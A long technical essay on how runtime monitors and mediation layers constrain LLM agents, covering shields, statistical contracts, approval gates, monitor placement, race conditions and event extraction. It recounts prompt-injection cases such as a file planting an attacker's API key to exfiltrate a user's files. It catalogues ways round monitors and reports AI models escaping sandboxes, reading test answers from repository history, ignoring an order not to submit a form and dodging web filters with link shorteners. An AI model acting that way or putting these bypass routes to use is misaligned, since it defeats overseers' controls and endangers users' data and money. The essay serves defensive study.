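Anthropic reported that prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.7 had a success rate of roughly 0.1% for one attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. The formula gives 9.5% for 100 independent attempts at 0.1%. Adaptation should make attacks more successful, so it's surprising that the measured rate is lower. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but there are at least two plausible reasons.

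One is rounding. A single-attempt rate of 0.057% would also round to 0.1%, and the formula would then give about 5.5% after 100 attempts.

The other is that attempts aren't independent. Some test scenarios are probably much easier to attack than others, and repeated attempts on a hard one mostly all fail. Suppose attacks succeed 1.25% of the time in 8% of the scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate is still 0.1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only 5.7% of the scenarios. This variation lowers the figure while adaptation raises it, so the size of either effect can't be worked out from the published numbers.

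Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) prove the general result behind this in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. If two components tend to fail together, the independence formula overstates the chance that at least one of them fails. The overstatement equals the covariance between their successes.

The same dependence is dangerous when a developer adds a second check as a backup, because the formula then understates the chance that both checks fail. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another, and scored the results with fixed rules instead of a model. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap significantly, but choosing the two models from different vendors made no significant further difference.

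Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses were independent, 1% of attacks would get past both. If their misses overlapped as much as the agents' failures did in this experiment, about 9.5% would get past both, so the second filter would add almost nothing. The experiment measured failures at ordinary tasks, not missed attacks, so the overlap for real filters could be quite different.

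A miss rate also depends on the attacks in the test. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving the company's coding agent a malicious prompt. The prompt looked like routine work but included a request to send out the colleague's credentials, and the agent complied in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences look for instructions that don't come from the user, but here the user had supplied them. An attack success rate of 0.1% on a benchmark is weak evidence about attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

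### An agent that looks for failing premises

The inequality P(V) ≤ P(F) holds for every agent, but both probabilities can depend on the agent. If an installation has one unmonitored route to the bank, a premise has failed, so P(F) is 1 and the inequality gives no useful bound. The actual chance of a violation is the chance that the agent finds and uses that route. An agent that systematically tries every route will find it, though a weak agent might never do so.

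The agent can also make a premise false. For example, if the agent can write to the monitor's configuration file, the premise that nobody has altered the monitor holds only until the agent edits that file.

Anthropic writes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions nobody thought to write down. It has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, search a code repository's history for the answers to a test, and identify the benchmark they were taking in order to decrypt its answer key. So a year without violations under one model is only modest evidence about the next. The evidence for complete mediation must hold even when the agent is looking for gaps.

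### Monitors that consult a classifier

An operator may want the monitor to block deceptive messages or requests that look malicious. No simple rule can recognise these, so developers use a learned classifier, often another language model. The soundness theorem still applies if the policy includes the condition "the classifier approved this message". It then proves that the classifier approved every message the monitor let through. It doesn't prove that those messages were harmless. The classifier has a miss rate, and the monitor can still let through the harmful messages it misses.

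Anthropic's coding agent has an automatic mode in which a classifier decides whether actions may proceed. Anthropic reports that the classifier catches roughly 83% of overeager behaviours before they execute. If misses were independent, the chance of at least one miss in ten such behaviours would be about 84%. An attacker who can test messages against the classifier will probably get past it more often.

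The induction still works if the classifier can only refuse actions, because an extra refusal leaves the trace unchanged. Suppose a payment must satisfy the fixed rules and also get the classifier's approval. A wrong decision by the classifier can then block a good payment or fail to stop a bad one that the rules permit, but it can't let through a payment that breaks the rules. If the classifier can also grant exceptions to the rules, its mistakes can break the policy, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base.

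David and colleagues use the safer arrangement. They put classifiers and content inspection in a separate layer, for which they claim no formal guarantee and report no measured performance. A second layer then enforces the contract on every event, regardless of the classifiers' output.

### Shields that bound a probability

Some operators want to limit a probability instead of forbidding an action. The company might accept at most a 1% chance of ever paying a fraudster, since criminals can take over a listed supplier's account. This rule limits how likely certain traces are, so no single trace can satisfy or violate it. It is therefore not a property in Schneider's sense, and guaranteeing it requires a model of how likely each outcome is.

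A *shield* is a monitor built on such a model, usually a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action. An algorithm can use the model to compute the lowest achievable risk in any state, meaning the probability of eventually reaching a bad state if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a bad state, however small the probability, so it blocks almost everything when almost every action carries some risk.

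A δ-shield is more permissive. It allows an action if the lowest achievable risk after the action, multiplied by a number δ between 0 and 1, is no greater than the lowest achievable risk before it. With δ = ½, each action may double the risk. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that this gives no guarantee about the total risk. For example, six allowed actions can raise an agent's risk from 1% to 64%.

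They also prove that no shield can keep every agent's risk below a chosen limit without interfering with some agents that are already sufficiently safe. Their proof uses an example in which the agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a safe action and an action that leads to disaster, and the limit on the probability of disaster is 50%.

| What the agent would do | Probability of disaster | Within the limit? |
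|---|---|---|
| Dangerous action in room 1, safe action in room 2 | 50% | Yes |
| Safe action in room 1, dangerous action in room 2 | 50% | Yes |
| Dangerous action in both rooms | 100% | No |

When the agent chooses the dangerous action in room 1, the shield can't observe what the agent would have done in room 2. If the shield allows the dangerous action in both rooms, it fails to stop the agent in the last row. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an agent that was within the limit. An ordinary monitor for a safety property doesn't have this problem, because it can evaluate each run separately.

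Heck and colleagues therefore offer shields that give up part of one aim. A pessimistic shield assumes the agent would do its worst everywhere else, which makes it safe, but in their experiments it permitted the same actions as a classical shield. An optimistic shield assumes the best and tracks the risk the agent has taken so far. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, and its safety guarantee is weaker. A third kind starts from a list of recorded situations and actions and permits as many of them as it can without breaking the limit. It is safe and becomes more permissive as the list grows, but the list may need to be very long.

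All these guarantees hold only within the assumed model. Engineers may be able to estimate the probabilities for a robot in a known building. It's hard to see how they would estimate them for an agent that reads an inbox, especially if an attacker writes some of the messages.

### Learning the model from the agent's behaviour

One answer is to learn the probabilities from recorded runs, as Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) do in *ProbGuard* for simulated household robots and self-driving cars. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for too long. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts the agent's moves between states in the recorded runs and converts the counts into a *Markov chain*, a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another.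 In one example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of 184 moves from a state in which it was off, a probability of 16.85%.

While the agent runs, ProbGuard finds the agent's current state and computes the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe one. If that probability falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. A warned agent can still continue, so in that mode ProbGuard isn't a monitor in the sense of the soundness theorem.

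The household agent used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Wang and colleagues report these results:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting removed most of the unsafe behaviour but also most of the agent's usefulness. The threshold was hard to set for the cars too. ProbGuard flagged none of the safe drives at θ = 0.3, 75% of them at θ = 0.5 and all of them at θ = 0.7.

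ProbGuard's guarantee is "probably approximately correct": with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of recorded runs, the estimated probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one. (This δ is unrelated to the δ in the shields.) For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Wang and colleagues calculate that the household models would need between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs, and the driving models between 185 and 1,016. They used 30 for each model and acknowledge that this is too few to certify anything. Even with enough runs, an estimated 90% chance of staying safe would mean only that the true chance was probably at least 80%.

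The guarantee also assumes that the agent's next state depends only on its current one, and that the expert's chosen facts capture everything relevant. If they leave something out, more data won't correct the error. A more serious problem for security is that the table describes the agent that produced the recorded runs. An agent following an injected instruction may behave in ways that don't appear in those runs, and a warning in the prompt is meant to change the behaviour the table describes. Unlike the soundness theorem, which covers all agents, ProbGuard's estimate applies to one agent under the recorded conditions.

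### Statistical contracts

A statistical contract is a claim about how often an agent follows a rule. Bhardwaj and colleagues use a definition called (p, δ, k)-satisfaction, which divides the rules into hard ones and soft ones. An agent meets the contract over a session if two conditions hold, given that the session starts in an acceptable state:

- With probability at least *p*, the agent never breaks a hard rule during the session.
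- With probability at least *p*, whenever the share of soft rules that the agent is following drops below 1 − δ, it returns to at least that level within *k* steps.

If *p* = 0.99, an agent could therefore break a hard rule in one session out of a hundred and still meet the contract. A company that runs 1,000 sessions a month could expect up to ten such sessions.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents, uses the same name for a different condition. In its definition, *k* is the number of consecutive observations, *p* is the share of them in which the agent must follow the contract, and δ is how far its behaviour may drift. An agent can meet one definition and fail the other, so people who compare these claims need to know which definition each one uses.

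The evidence for a statistical contract comes from test runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues' certificates assume that tasks are drawn independently from a single distribution, and each certificate applies only to the tested mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents. The assumption fails if an attacker chooses inputs after studying the agent's earlier responses, or if a supplier changes its invoice format in a way that affects the agent's performance.

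The certified numbers can also be low. For a chain of four agents that each succeed 75% of the time, the guaranteed chance that all four succeed is zero without information about how their failures overlap, because each could fail on a different quarter of the tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured the overlap in their own four-stage tests and could then certify a success rate of at least 41%.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper that argues for contracts of this kind, accepts that its bounds are meaningful only if the contracts stay stable in use. It identifies two kinds of drift that could undermine them: the environment may move away from the certified conditions, or the model may produce new kinds of plans. The paper leaves automatic methods for updating the contracts to future work.

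Statistical contracts are more useful for goals that a monitor can't enforce. The company could test its agent on a random sample of past invoices and certify that it pays at least 95% of valid ones within 30 days. If the certificate is wrong, some suppliers will wait longer for their money, but the monitor will still refuse any payment that would go to an unlisted account or take the day's total above £10,000.

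## Making every action pass through the monitor

The soundness theorem is useful only if mediation is complete, and that depends on where the developer puts the check.

### Where the check can sit

When the accounts agent pays a supplier, its program calls a payment function, which may pass the request to a separate tool server. The operating system then opens a connection to the bank and sends the request over the network. If the agent runs in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), the request also passes from that machine to the host, the real computer it runs on. A developer can put a check at any of these points.

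| Place of the check | What the monitor observes | What it misses | What can go round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code inserted into the agent program | Tool name, account and amount | Anything the program does without a matching call | A script that the agent writes and runs |
| Proxy in front of the tools | Each tool call and its result | What a tool does while it runs | Built-in tools, or any other route to the network |
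| System calls | Every file opened, program started and connection made | The purpose of these operations and the content of encrypted traffic | Programs outside the monitored group, or a flaw in the operating system |
| Network exit | Destinations, and whole requests if the proxy decrypts them | File changes and communication within the machine | A second route to the network |
| Virtual machine boundary | All file changes and network traffic that leave the machine | Which tool or instruction caused them | Host software that acts on the agent's files, or a flaw in the virtual machine |

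FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), inserts its check into the agent program. It uses aspect-oriented programming, in which a developer writes a piece of code once and a tool inserts it wherever the program matches a description. FORGE's description covers tool calls and web requests. Before each of these runs, the inserted code calls a monitor, which applies rules written in the logic language Datalog to the agent's history. The action runs only if the monitor allows it.

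*Securing AI agents*, a post by FORGE's developers, divides the guarantee into two requirements. The description of which actions to check must match every action that has an outside effect, and each check must make the decision the policy requires. An induction like the one for the accounts monitor proves only the second requirement. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) note in *KAIROS* that FORGE leaves out raw network connections, standard input and output, and the effects of shell commands. If the accounts agent can run shell commands and read the bank password, a short script could make a payment that FORGE never checks.

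Tool calls and their results both pass through ARM, the proxy in *Causality Laundering*, so ARM can record where the agent's data came from. But it treats each tool call as one step, so if a tool runs a script, ARM checks the request to run the script but not what the script then does.

A program normally has to make a *system call*, a request to the operating system's kernel, to open a file or a connection, so a check on system calls covers scripts too. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts these calls before the kernel executes them, so it can block one harmful operation inside a tool run and let the rest continue. It handles common cases with a prepared profile and uses a language model to judge whether any other operation is safe and whether the task needs it. The model can also extend its approval of one resource to everything under the same parent, which saves time but lets through files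 it never checked. Because this model can grant permission, it belongs to the trusted computing base.

### The trade between meaning and coverage

To apply the accounts policy, the monitor needs an account number and an amount. It receives both as labelled arguments at a tool proxy, but encryption hides them at the level of system calls, so a monitor there can't distinguish £50 from £5,000.

A proxy at the network exit can decrypt the content. Kairos, the system that Hempel and colleagues built, ends the agent's encrypted connection at its own proxy, reads the request and forwards it. Programs in the virtual machine accept the proxy as genuine because Hempel and colleagues install its certificate authority there. The monitor then has the whole request, but it still needs the bank's format to find the amount. Hempel and colleagues call this a semantic gap. Rules about files and requests can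 express only some of the policies that rules about tools can, because they can refer only to a path or destination and the values sent, not to an operation and the role of each argument.

A tool call doesn't always show what the user wanted, even when the monitor receives the exact call. In an example from *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), an agent reads "clean up old records" as permission for bulk deletion and calls a deletion tool with a wildcard. Neither the tool nor the argument shows whether the user wanted that many records deleted.

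An installation can combine layers to cover every route out and still check what each action means. The operating system or virtual machine blocks every route except one, and a tool-level monitor sits on that route. Because a script has no other way to send a payment, the monitor can check payments without finding every script, and the lower layer only has to block all other traffic, whatever it contains. Keeping credentials away from the agent also helps. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, the user's credentials stay in the host's keychain and never enter the virtual machine.

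The developer still has to find all the paths, and it's easy to miscount them. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system for agents called Anima OS, originally claimed that the system mediated all 123 of its paths. The claim was withdrawn after a new test program listed 59 paths from agents to the system, of which 43 passed a check. Mediation was complete for the tools and functions that agents are supposed to use, but six system-call paths remained open.

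### Approval gates that let actions through

A framework can have a check in the right place and still proceed without waiting for the result. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks to see whether their stop controls prevent actions. These controls pause a run for human approval, cancel it or impose a time limit. The basic tests used small fixed programs instead of a language model, so any failure came from the framework.

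Five of the six frameworks can pause to ask for approval before an action, but in all five the pause stopped only the branch of the program that asked. A payment on a parallel branch of the same step went ahead during the pause, so a user who then clicked "reject" was too late to stop it. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run.

Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph, one of the five frameworks. While the workflows were paused for approval, all 577 actions parallel to the approval request in the same step still ran. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps ran, nor did any of the 363 actions that depended on the approval. In other tests, some frameworks repeated an action when a paused run resumed, or let an action take effect after reporting the run as cancelled.

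When Khan connected live models to LangGraph, actions ran despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This happened in 133 of 300 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model. LangGraph executed the action early every time a model proposed the parallel calls. Khan chose three tasks that tend to provoke such calls, so these rates don't measure how often the fault occurs in ordinary use. On an outside benchmark, none of the 71 batches containing a consequential call also contained a harmless lookup, though GPT-4o sometimes put two consequential calls in one batch.

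According to Khan, a framework that runs branches in parallel can prevent the fault by making every branch with an outside effect wait for the approval, or by holding each action at a checkpoint that the step's own schedule doesn't control. The framework's developers could build this checkpoint in, but a company can install an external one without waiting for them.

Khan's external checkpoint is SoundGate, a small program that each tool must ask before it acts. Every request names its run and carries a key that should stay the same if the framework repeats the request. SoundGate keeps four properties:

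1. It holds an action that needs approval until somebody decides.
2. It never releases a rejected action, even if the tool asks again.
3. It releases an action with a given run and key at most once.
4. After somebody cancels a run, it refuses all later actions from that run and drops any that it was holding.

With SoundGate in place, no action escaped in any of the 1,200 runs. SoundGate also released all 20 legitimate actions in a separate test on benchmark tasks, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds.

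Khan used a model checker, TLC, to explore every order in which requests, decisions and cancellations could arrive in a small system. The largest search covered about 75 million states and found no violation. A machine-checked proof extends the result to any number of runs and keys. Both apply to a mathematical model of the gate. To compare the model with the program, Khan ran the same 12 million random operations on each, and the results matched every time. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the two match. The work also exposed real faults, including one that could release the same held action twice.

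All four properties assume that every tool call goes through SoundGate first and runs only if SoundGate permits it. Khan writes that this condition is "discharged operationally" and "not proved". Developers can meet it most simply by wrapping each tool in code, 22 lines in Python, that requests permission from SoundGate. A separate program can search for calls that skip the wrapper, but it misses calls inside other companies' code and calls constructed at run time.

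The operating system can enforce the condition more strictly. Khan ran tools in an isolated network where they could reach only the gate, and separately tested kernel filters that blocked connections to every other address. Neither method covers files, local connections or shared memory, so Khan added kernel rules for those. An unwrapped test tool got out through all three channels without these rules and through none with them.

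These restrictions matter most when a developer forgets to wrap a tool. If wrappers are the only protection, the tool acts without a check and the mistake may go unnoticed. If the kernel blocks routes that bypass the monitor, the tool's first outside action fails with an error, and somebody will probably investigate.

A tool confined this strictly can reach only the gate, so it can't contact the bank even after the gate releases the payment. The company needs another program, outside the confinement, to carry out released payments, and that program becomes part of the trusted computing base.

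### Holding effects until there is more evidence

Kairos puts the whole agent inside a virtual machine and the monitor on the host. The agent's developer doesn't have to change anything, so Kairos can also contain closed-source agents. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts all reach the monitor as the same kinds of file operations and network requests.

Hempel and colleagues claim three guarantees, even if the agent is fully hostile: every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and no effect that the monitor refuses becomes visible outside. The guarantees assume that the virtual machine has no other channels, that the host and monitor work correctly, and that the company providing the model doesn't collude with the attacker.

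These guarantees don't cover whether the monitor releases the right effects, which can be hard to decide when the agent proposes them. Suppose a web page tells a coding agent to install a commit hook, a script that runs whenever someone records a change to the code. Many legitimate projects use commit hooks, so a monitor that refuses them all will break normal work. If the monitor allows them, it may leave a malicious script in place.

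Kairos can postpone the decision, much as an edit automaton does. It stores the hook in a copy of the files that only the agent can use and lets the agent continue. When the agent records a change, the hook runs and tries to send out the user's private key. The policy blocks that request. A second language model, which Hempel and colleagues call an oracle, then reviews what happened and discards the hook.

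Kairos can hold a request that changes something elsewhere, such as a payment, while the agent continues with a placeholder reply. If the agent needs the real answer, as when it fetches a page, the monitor must decide whether to allow the request before sending it. If Kairos later refuses a held payment, the model's context may still contain a placeholder reply indicating that it succeeded, so Kairos has to tell the agent that the payment never happened.

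Hempel and colleagues report these results:

| Benchmark and agent | Successful attacks without Kairos | Successful attacks with Kairos | Ordinary tasks completed without Kairos | Ordinary tasks completed with Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o mini | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

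AutoDojo's attacker rewrites its injections after each failure, which probably explains some of the higher success rate. The attacks that still worked relied on tasks where the user told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's. On AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, Kairos also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 55.5% to 37.1%, because later steps often depended on effects that Kairos was holding.

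To see what the delay and the oracle contribute, Hempel and colleagues made Kairos refuse everything the policy didn't clearly permit. On AgentDojo, attack success barely changed, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. The fixed policy therefore provided most of the security, while the oracle made the system useful. A fixed limit such as £10,000 a day should be one of the rules that forbid an effect outright, because the oracle can't override those.

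The benchmark results don't test the virtual machine boundary, so the claim of complete mediation rests on the design and its assumptions. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so no effects crossed the boundary. Hempel and colleagues instead wrote an adapter that passed each named tool call to the monitor, which gave the monitor more information than it would get from real files and requests. They did measure the delay at the real boundary, which was about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per request.

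### Two payments at once

The soundness theorem also assumes that the monitor handles one proposal at a time. With £9,900 already spent, two copies of the monitor could handle two £100 payments like this:

| Step | What happens | Recorded total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy A reads the total | £9,900 |
| 2 | Copy B reads the total | £9,900 |
| 3 | A finds that its payment would bring the total to £10,000, and allows it | £9,900 |
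| 4 | B makes the same calculation and allows its payment | £9,900 |
| 5 | A records its new total | £10,000 |
| 6 | B records its new total | £10,000 |

Both payments go to the bank, so £10,100 leaves the account. The record shows only £10,000, because B's update replaced A's instead of adding to it. Anyone who checks the record afterwards will think the limit held.

The excess can be much larger. Suppose the agent has made four payments of £2,000 and proposes ten more at once. If every check reads a total of £8,000 and a count of four, all ten payments pass and the day's spending reaches £28,000. An agent can attempt this without special access, because many frameworks let a model propose several tool calls in one turn.

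The remedy is to reserve the money before executing the payment. The monitor checks the limit and adds the payment to the total in a single operation that no other request can interrupt. Once it has reserved the first £100, the total is £10,000, so it refuses the second.

Khan can divide SoundGate's work among independent copies of the monitor, each responsible for different runs, because each of its four properties concerns only one run. A daily limit may cover many runs, so the company would have to keep one total shared by all copies or give each copy part of the allowance, such as £5,000 each for two copies.

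The reservation must also survive a crash. SoundGate has a mode in which it writes each decision that changes its state to a log, waits for the disk to confirm it, and only then replies to the tool. After a restart, it reads the log before it accepts new requests. If the accounts monitor worked the same way, a crash during a £100 payment could have these results:

- If the monitor crashes before it finishes the log entry, the tool has no permission and no money has moved. The agent can ask again.
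- If it crashes after the disk confirms the entry but before it replies, the total includes £100 that nobody has paid.
- If the tool receives permission and then crashes, the bank may or may not have the payment. The log can't settle which, but the total includes the £100 either way.

The recorded total is therefore never lower than the money spent through the monitor, so the limit holds. However, some payments may never happen. If the agent repeats a request marked as released in the log, SoundGate refuses it as a duplicate, since the tool may already have acted. Someone then has to check with the bank and deal with any payment that didn't go through.

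After Khan killed SoundGate during a run and restarted it, it still refused duplicates and actions from cancelled runs. SoundGate can ignore a half-written entry at the end of its log, because no tool has received permission based on that entry. If it finds damage earlier in the log, it won't start until an operator repairs the log. Tools must also refuse to act when they can't reach the gate, or an attacker could bypass the gate by crashing it.

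### How installed systems lose coverage

A system that starts with complete mediation can lose it when someone adds a tool. If developers write a separate check for each action, a new action may have none. FORGE avoids this problem for new tools whose calls fit its description, but not for a tool that opens a raw network connection. Models can also call tools that don't exist, so the code that handles unknown names needs a check too. In one test, Khan excluded 117 of 1,000 Llama runs because the model had invented tool names.

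A tool may also change after someone approves it. Anthropic notes that users can inspect a tool on their own machine and pin its version, but the operator of a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time. The monitor may then receive the same tool name and arguments as before, even though the tool does something different with them.

An action can also bypass the monitor by running before the monitor starts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users whether they trust a folder before it works there, but it used to read the folder's settings before asking. Those settings could define a command to run automatically, so if someone downloaded a project to review it, Claude Code could run an attacker's command before they answered. Anthropic fixed this and two similar start-up flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading or running anything from the project.

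Software outside the boundary can act on what the agent produces. If Kairos releases a malicious commit hook and the user later commits a change on the host, the hook will run there with the user's permissions. The monitor checked the agent's file change, but the harmful action comes from trusted software whose actions don't pass through the monitor. The policy therefore can't treat a file that other programs will execute as an ordinary file.

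Developers sometimes move software outside the boundary for practical reasons. Claude Cowork originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, so it could not work when that machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host and left code execution inside, and says this had little effect on security because the virtual machine still restricts the code that the agent runs. It also moved local tool servers to the host, partly because some of them need to communicate with programs there. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other user-installed software, and administrators decide which to allow. The virtual machine no longer limits what the servers do, so a company that relies on it for complete mediation has to monitor them separately.

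An exception for the model's provider can leave another gap. Kairos decrypts and logs traffic to the provider but always releases it, because the agent can't work without the model. Kairos assumes that the provider doesn't collude with the attacker, but this wouldn't prevent a leak like the earlier one through Anthropic's servers, where the attacker needed only an account. A monitor has to distinguish requests to the model from other requests to the provider's servers.

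### Removing a channel or filtering it

Anthropic faced this choice in its own tests. On 9 October 2026, it published a report on Claude models that had taken unintended actions on live websites, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. One model met an error in a university's online analysis tool, found a flaw in a script and used it to run commands on the university's server. Another submitted an online form even though it had been told to stop before submitting it.

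Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic limited the length of web addresses in some of its fetch tools, partly to block injection attacks. Several models, including Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5, got around the limit with free link-shortening services. The shortened addresses passed the filter but led to addresses it would have blocked.

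Anthropic responded by extending its cutoff of live internet access to cover all its internal evaluations until it can show its safeguards are reliable. It moved some public evaluations offline and stopped running others. It also updated its filters, which, according to The Tribune, blocked every reported case when Anthropic tested them. This is limited evidence that the filters would block new attempts, because Anthropic already knew what the reported cases looked like.

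An operator can remove a channel without predicting how an agent might misuse it. The accounts agent needs an invoice inbox and a payment tool but not the web, so the company loses little by blocking web access. If a research agent has to read current websites, its operator has to rely on filters or give it saved copies of pages.

Developers may believe they have removed a channel that is still open. In July 2026 Anthropic found records of cybersecurity tests in which Claude models may have reached the internet, and stopped all such tests the same day. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the internet access to a misconfiguration in another company's test environment. The models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents.

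Operators therefore need to test that the channel is closed, and the test must detect a restriction that isn't working. Before Khan tests one of the kernel's file rules, a program applies a kernel rule that forbids a write and then attempts that write. If the write succeeds, the kernel isn't enforcing the rule, and the test stops instead of reporting a pass.

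## Making the monitor's record match the real action

The accounts monitor receives only a description of a payment, such as "£1,800 to supplier 17", and decides whether the policy allows it. If the description is wrong, the monitor can apply the policy correctly and still let through a payment that breaks it.

### The three duties of event extraction

In David and colleagues' model, the record of an event contains the class of effect, its parameters, the time and the agent's identity. For a web request, the parameters are the destination, port, transport protocol, method and size. Event extraction produces this record from the action the agent's program is about to take. A single tool call can produce several events, and the monitor checks each one.

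Anyone who applies the soundness theorem to a real system has to show three things:

- Event mapping: every real effect of the kinds in the model has a correct event to represent it.
- Mediation coverage: each event reaches the monitor before the effect happens, and a refused effect doesn't happen.
- Disclosure extraction: each event lists every flow of data that the operator has chosen to control.

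Mediation coverage depends mostly on where the developer places the check. The other two duties can fail even when every request goes through the monitor.

A record can be accurate and still omit something the operator cares about. David and colleagues' record of a web request leaves out the request's content and its path, the part of the address after the server's name. The monitor therefore can't allow a request for a public page and refuse a similar one for an administrator's page on the same server. The monitor can count the bytes a request sends, but it decides before the reply arrives, so counting the bytes that come back requires either a reservation beforehand or a second event afterwards.

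Data flows are harder to extract because they often depend on what the agent did earlier. Whether an email discloses a security flaw may depend on which files the agent read an hour earlier. The contract's disclosure check uses only the labels on the current event, so the extractor has to track this history and put the result in those labels. If it labels a vulnerability report as a routine update, the monitor will apply the wrong rule. Information hidden inside a correctly labelled message is a separate problem.

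### Four translations that can fail

People write policies in terms of names, but computers act on something more specific, and the two can come apart.

The first example is a domain name. A monitor might look up the name of an approved website, find a permitted network address and allow the request. If the agent's program then looks the name up again, whoever controls the name can return a different address, perhaps one inside the company's own network, which is known as DNS rebinding. David and colleagues therefore translate names into addresses before enforcement starts. Their compiler follows aliases according to fixed rules, rejects private addresses unless the operator has listed them, and pins the resulting addresses and ports for a set period. If an address changes, somebody has to show again that the translation is right. Many websites can share one address, so a pinned address may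 still lead to a site that wasn't approved.

File paths have a similar problem. A folder the agent is allowed to use can contain a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location. If the monitor checks only the text of the path, it sees a path inside the permitted folder, but the operating system follows the link to a location outside it. Anthropic warns that a monitor has to resolve links before it validates the path. The link also has to stay the same until the program opens the file, or the check is out of date.

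It's even harder to tell what a shell command will do from its text. David and colleagues record the program's hash and arguments, which identify the program that starts. But if that program is an interpreter such as Python, its hash is the same for every script it runs. Recording the script's hash as well helps only if nothing can change the script before it runs, and even an unchanged script may behave differently depending on the data it reads. So the monitor still has to check whatever the program tries to do.

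To check a tool call, the monitor relies on someone's statement of what the tool does. In *Agenra*, a developer declares each tool's effects and the arguments that determine them. The declaration for a mail tool might state that it sends a message to the address in its "recipient" argument, so the monitor checks that address. The monitor rejects any call with an undeclared argument, which would catch a "copy to" field that the developer forgot to declare. But it can't catch a mail tool that always sends a second copy to its maker, because *Agenra* assumes that tools perform only their declared effects. The monitor also depends on the developer to label data correctly. A developer can declare that a redaction tool's output is public even if confidential text remains in it.

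### A listed supplier with new bank details

Suppose the company's payment tool takes a supplier number and looks up the bank account in a supplier database. The monitor's list now contains 40 supplier numbers instead of 40 accounts. A fraudster posing as supplier 17 asks the company to update the supplier's bank details, and an employee does so. When the agent later proposes paying £1,800 to supplier 17, the monitor allows it because the number is on its list and the amount is within the limits. The tool then sends the money to the fraudster.

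The monitor checked the supplier number correctly, but the policy was supposed to control who receives the money. Event mapping failed because the record wrongly lists supplier 17 as the payee. If the agent can edit the database, an injected instruction could cause the same loss in two routine-looking steps, an update and a payment.

The accounts policy as first written avoids this, since its list contains the accounts themselves. After the change, the tool would try to pay an account that isn't on the list, and the monitor would refuse. This works only if the monitor checks the account number that the bank will receive, and if the list is independent of the database. If a program copies the database into the list every night, the fraudster's account will be on the list by morning. The monitor's record of the payment will then be accurate but the policy will be wrong, so better event extraction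 won't help. The company could instead have someone phone the supplier, on a number it already had, before adding any new account to the list.

### An approved domain and somebody else's account

The leak through Anthropic's servers happened in Claude Cowork, even though its exit filter identified the destination correctly. The filter let the agent contact only approved domains, including Anthropic's API. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) reported on 14 January that the security firm PromptArmor had found a way to misuse this.

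The attack began with a malicious file in the folder the user had shared with the agent. The file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, a code that identifies which Anthropic account a request belongs to. The agent followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and sent them to Anthropic's file-storage service with that key. The filter checked the destination, found it on the list and let the request through. The files arrived in the attacker's account, where the attacker could retrieve them.

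Every statement in the filter's record was true, but the record omitted the key fact, whose account would receive the files. This was a failure of disclosure extraction, one of the three duties. The operator wanted to control where the user's files went, and "Anthropic" was too broad a description of the destination.

Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's interface. The proxy passes a request only if it carries the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects a request with an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf. The token check has to run inside the virtual machine because a request's origin can't be identified on Anthropic's servers, where a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer's program.

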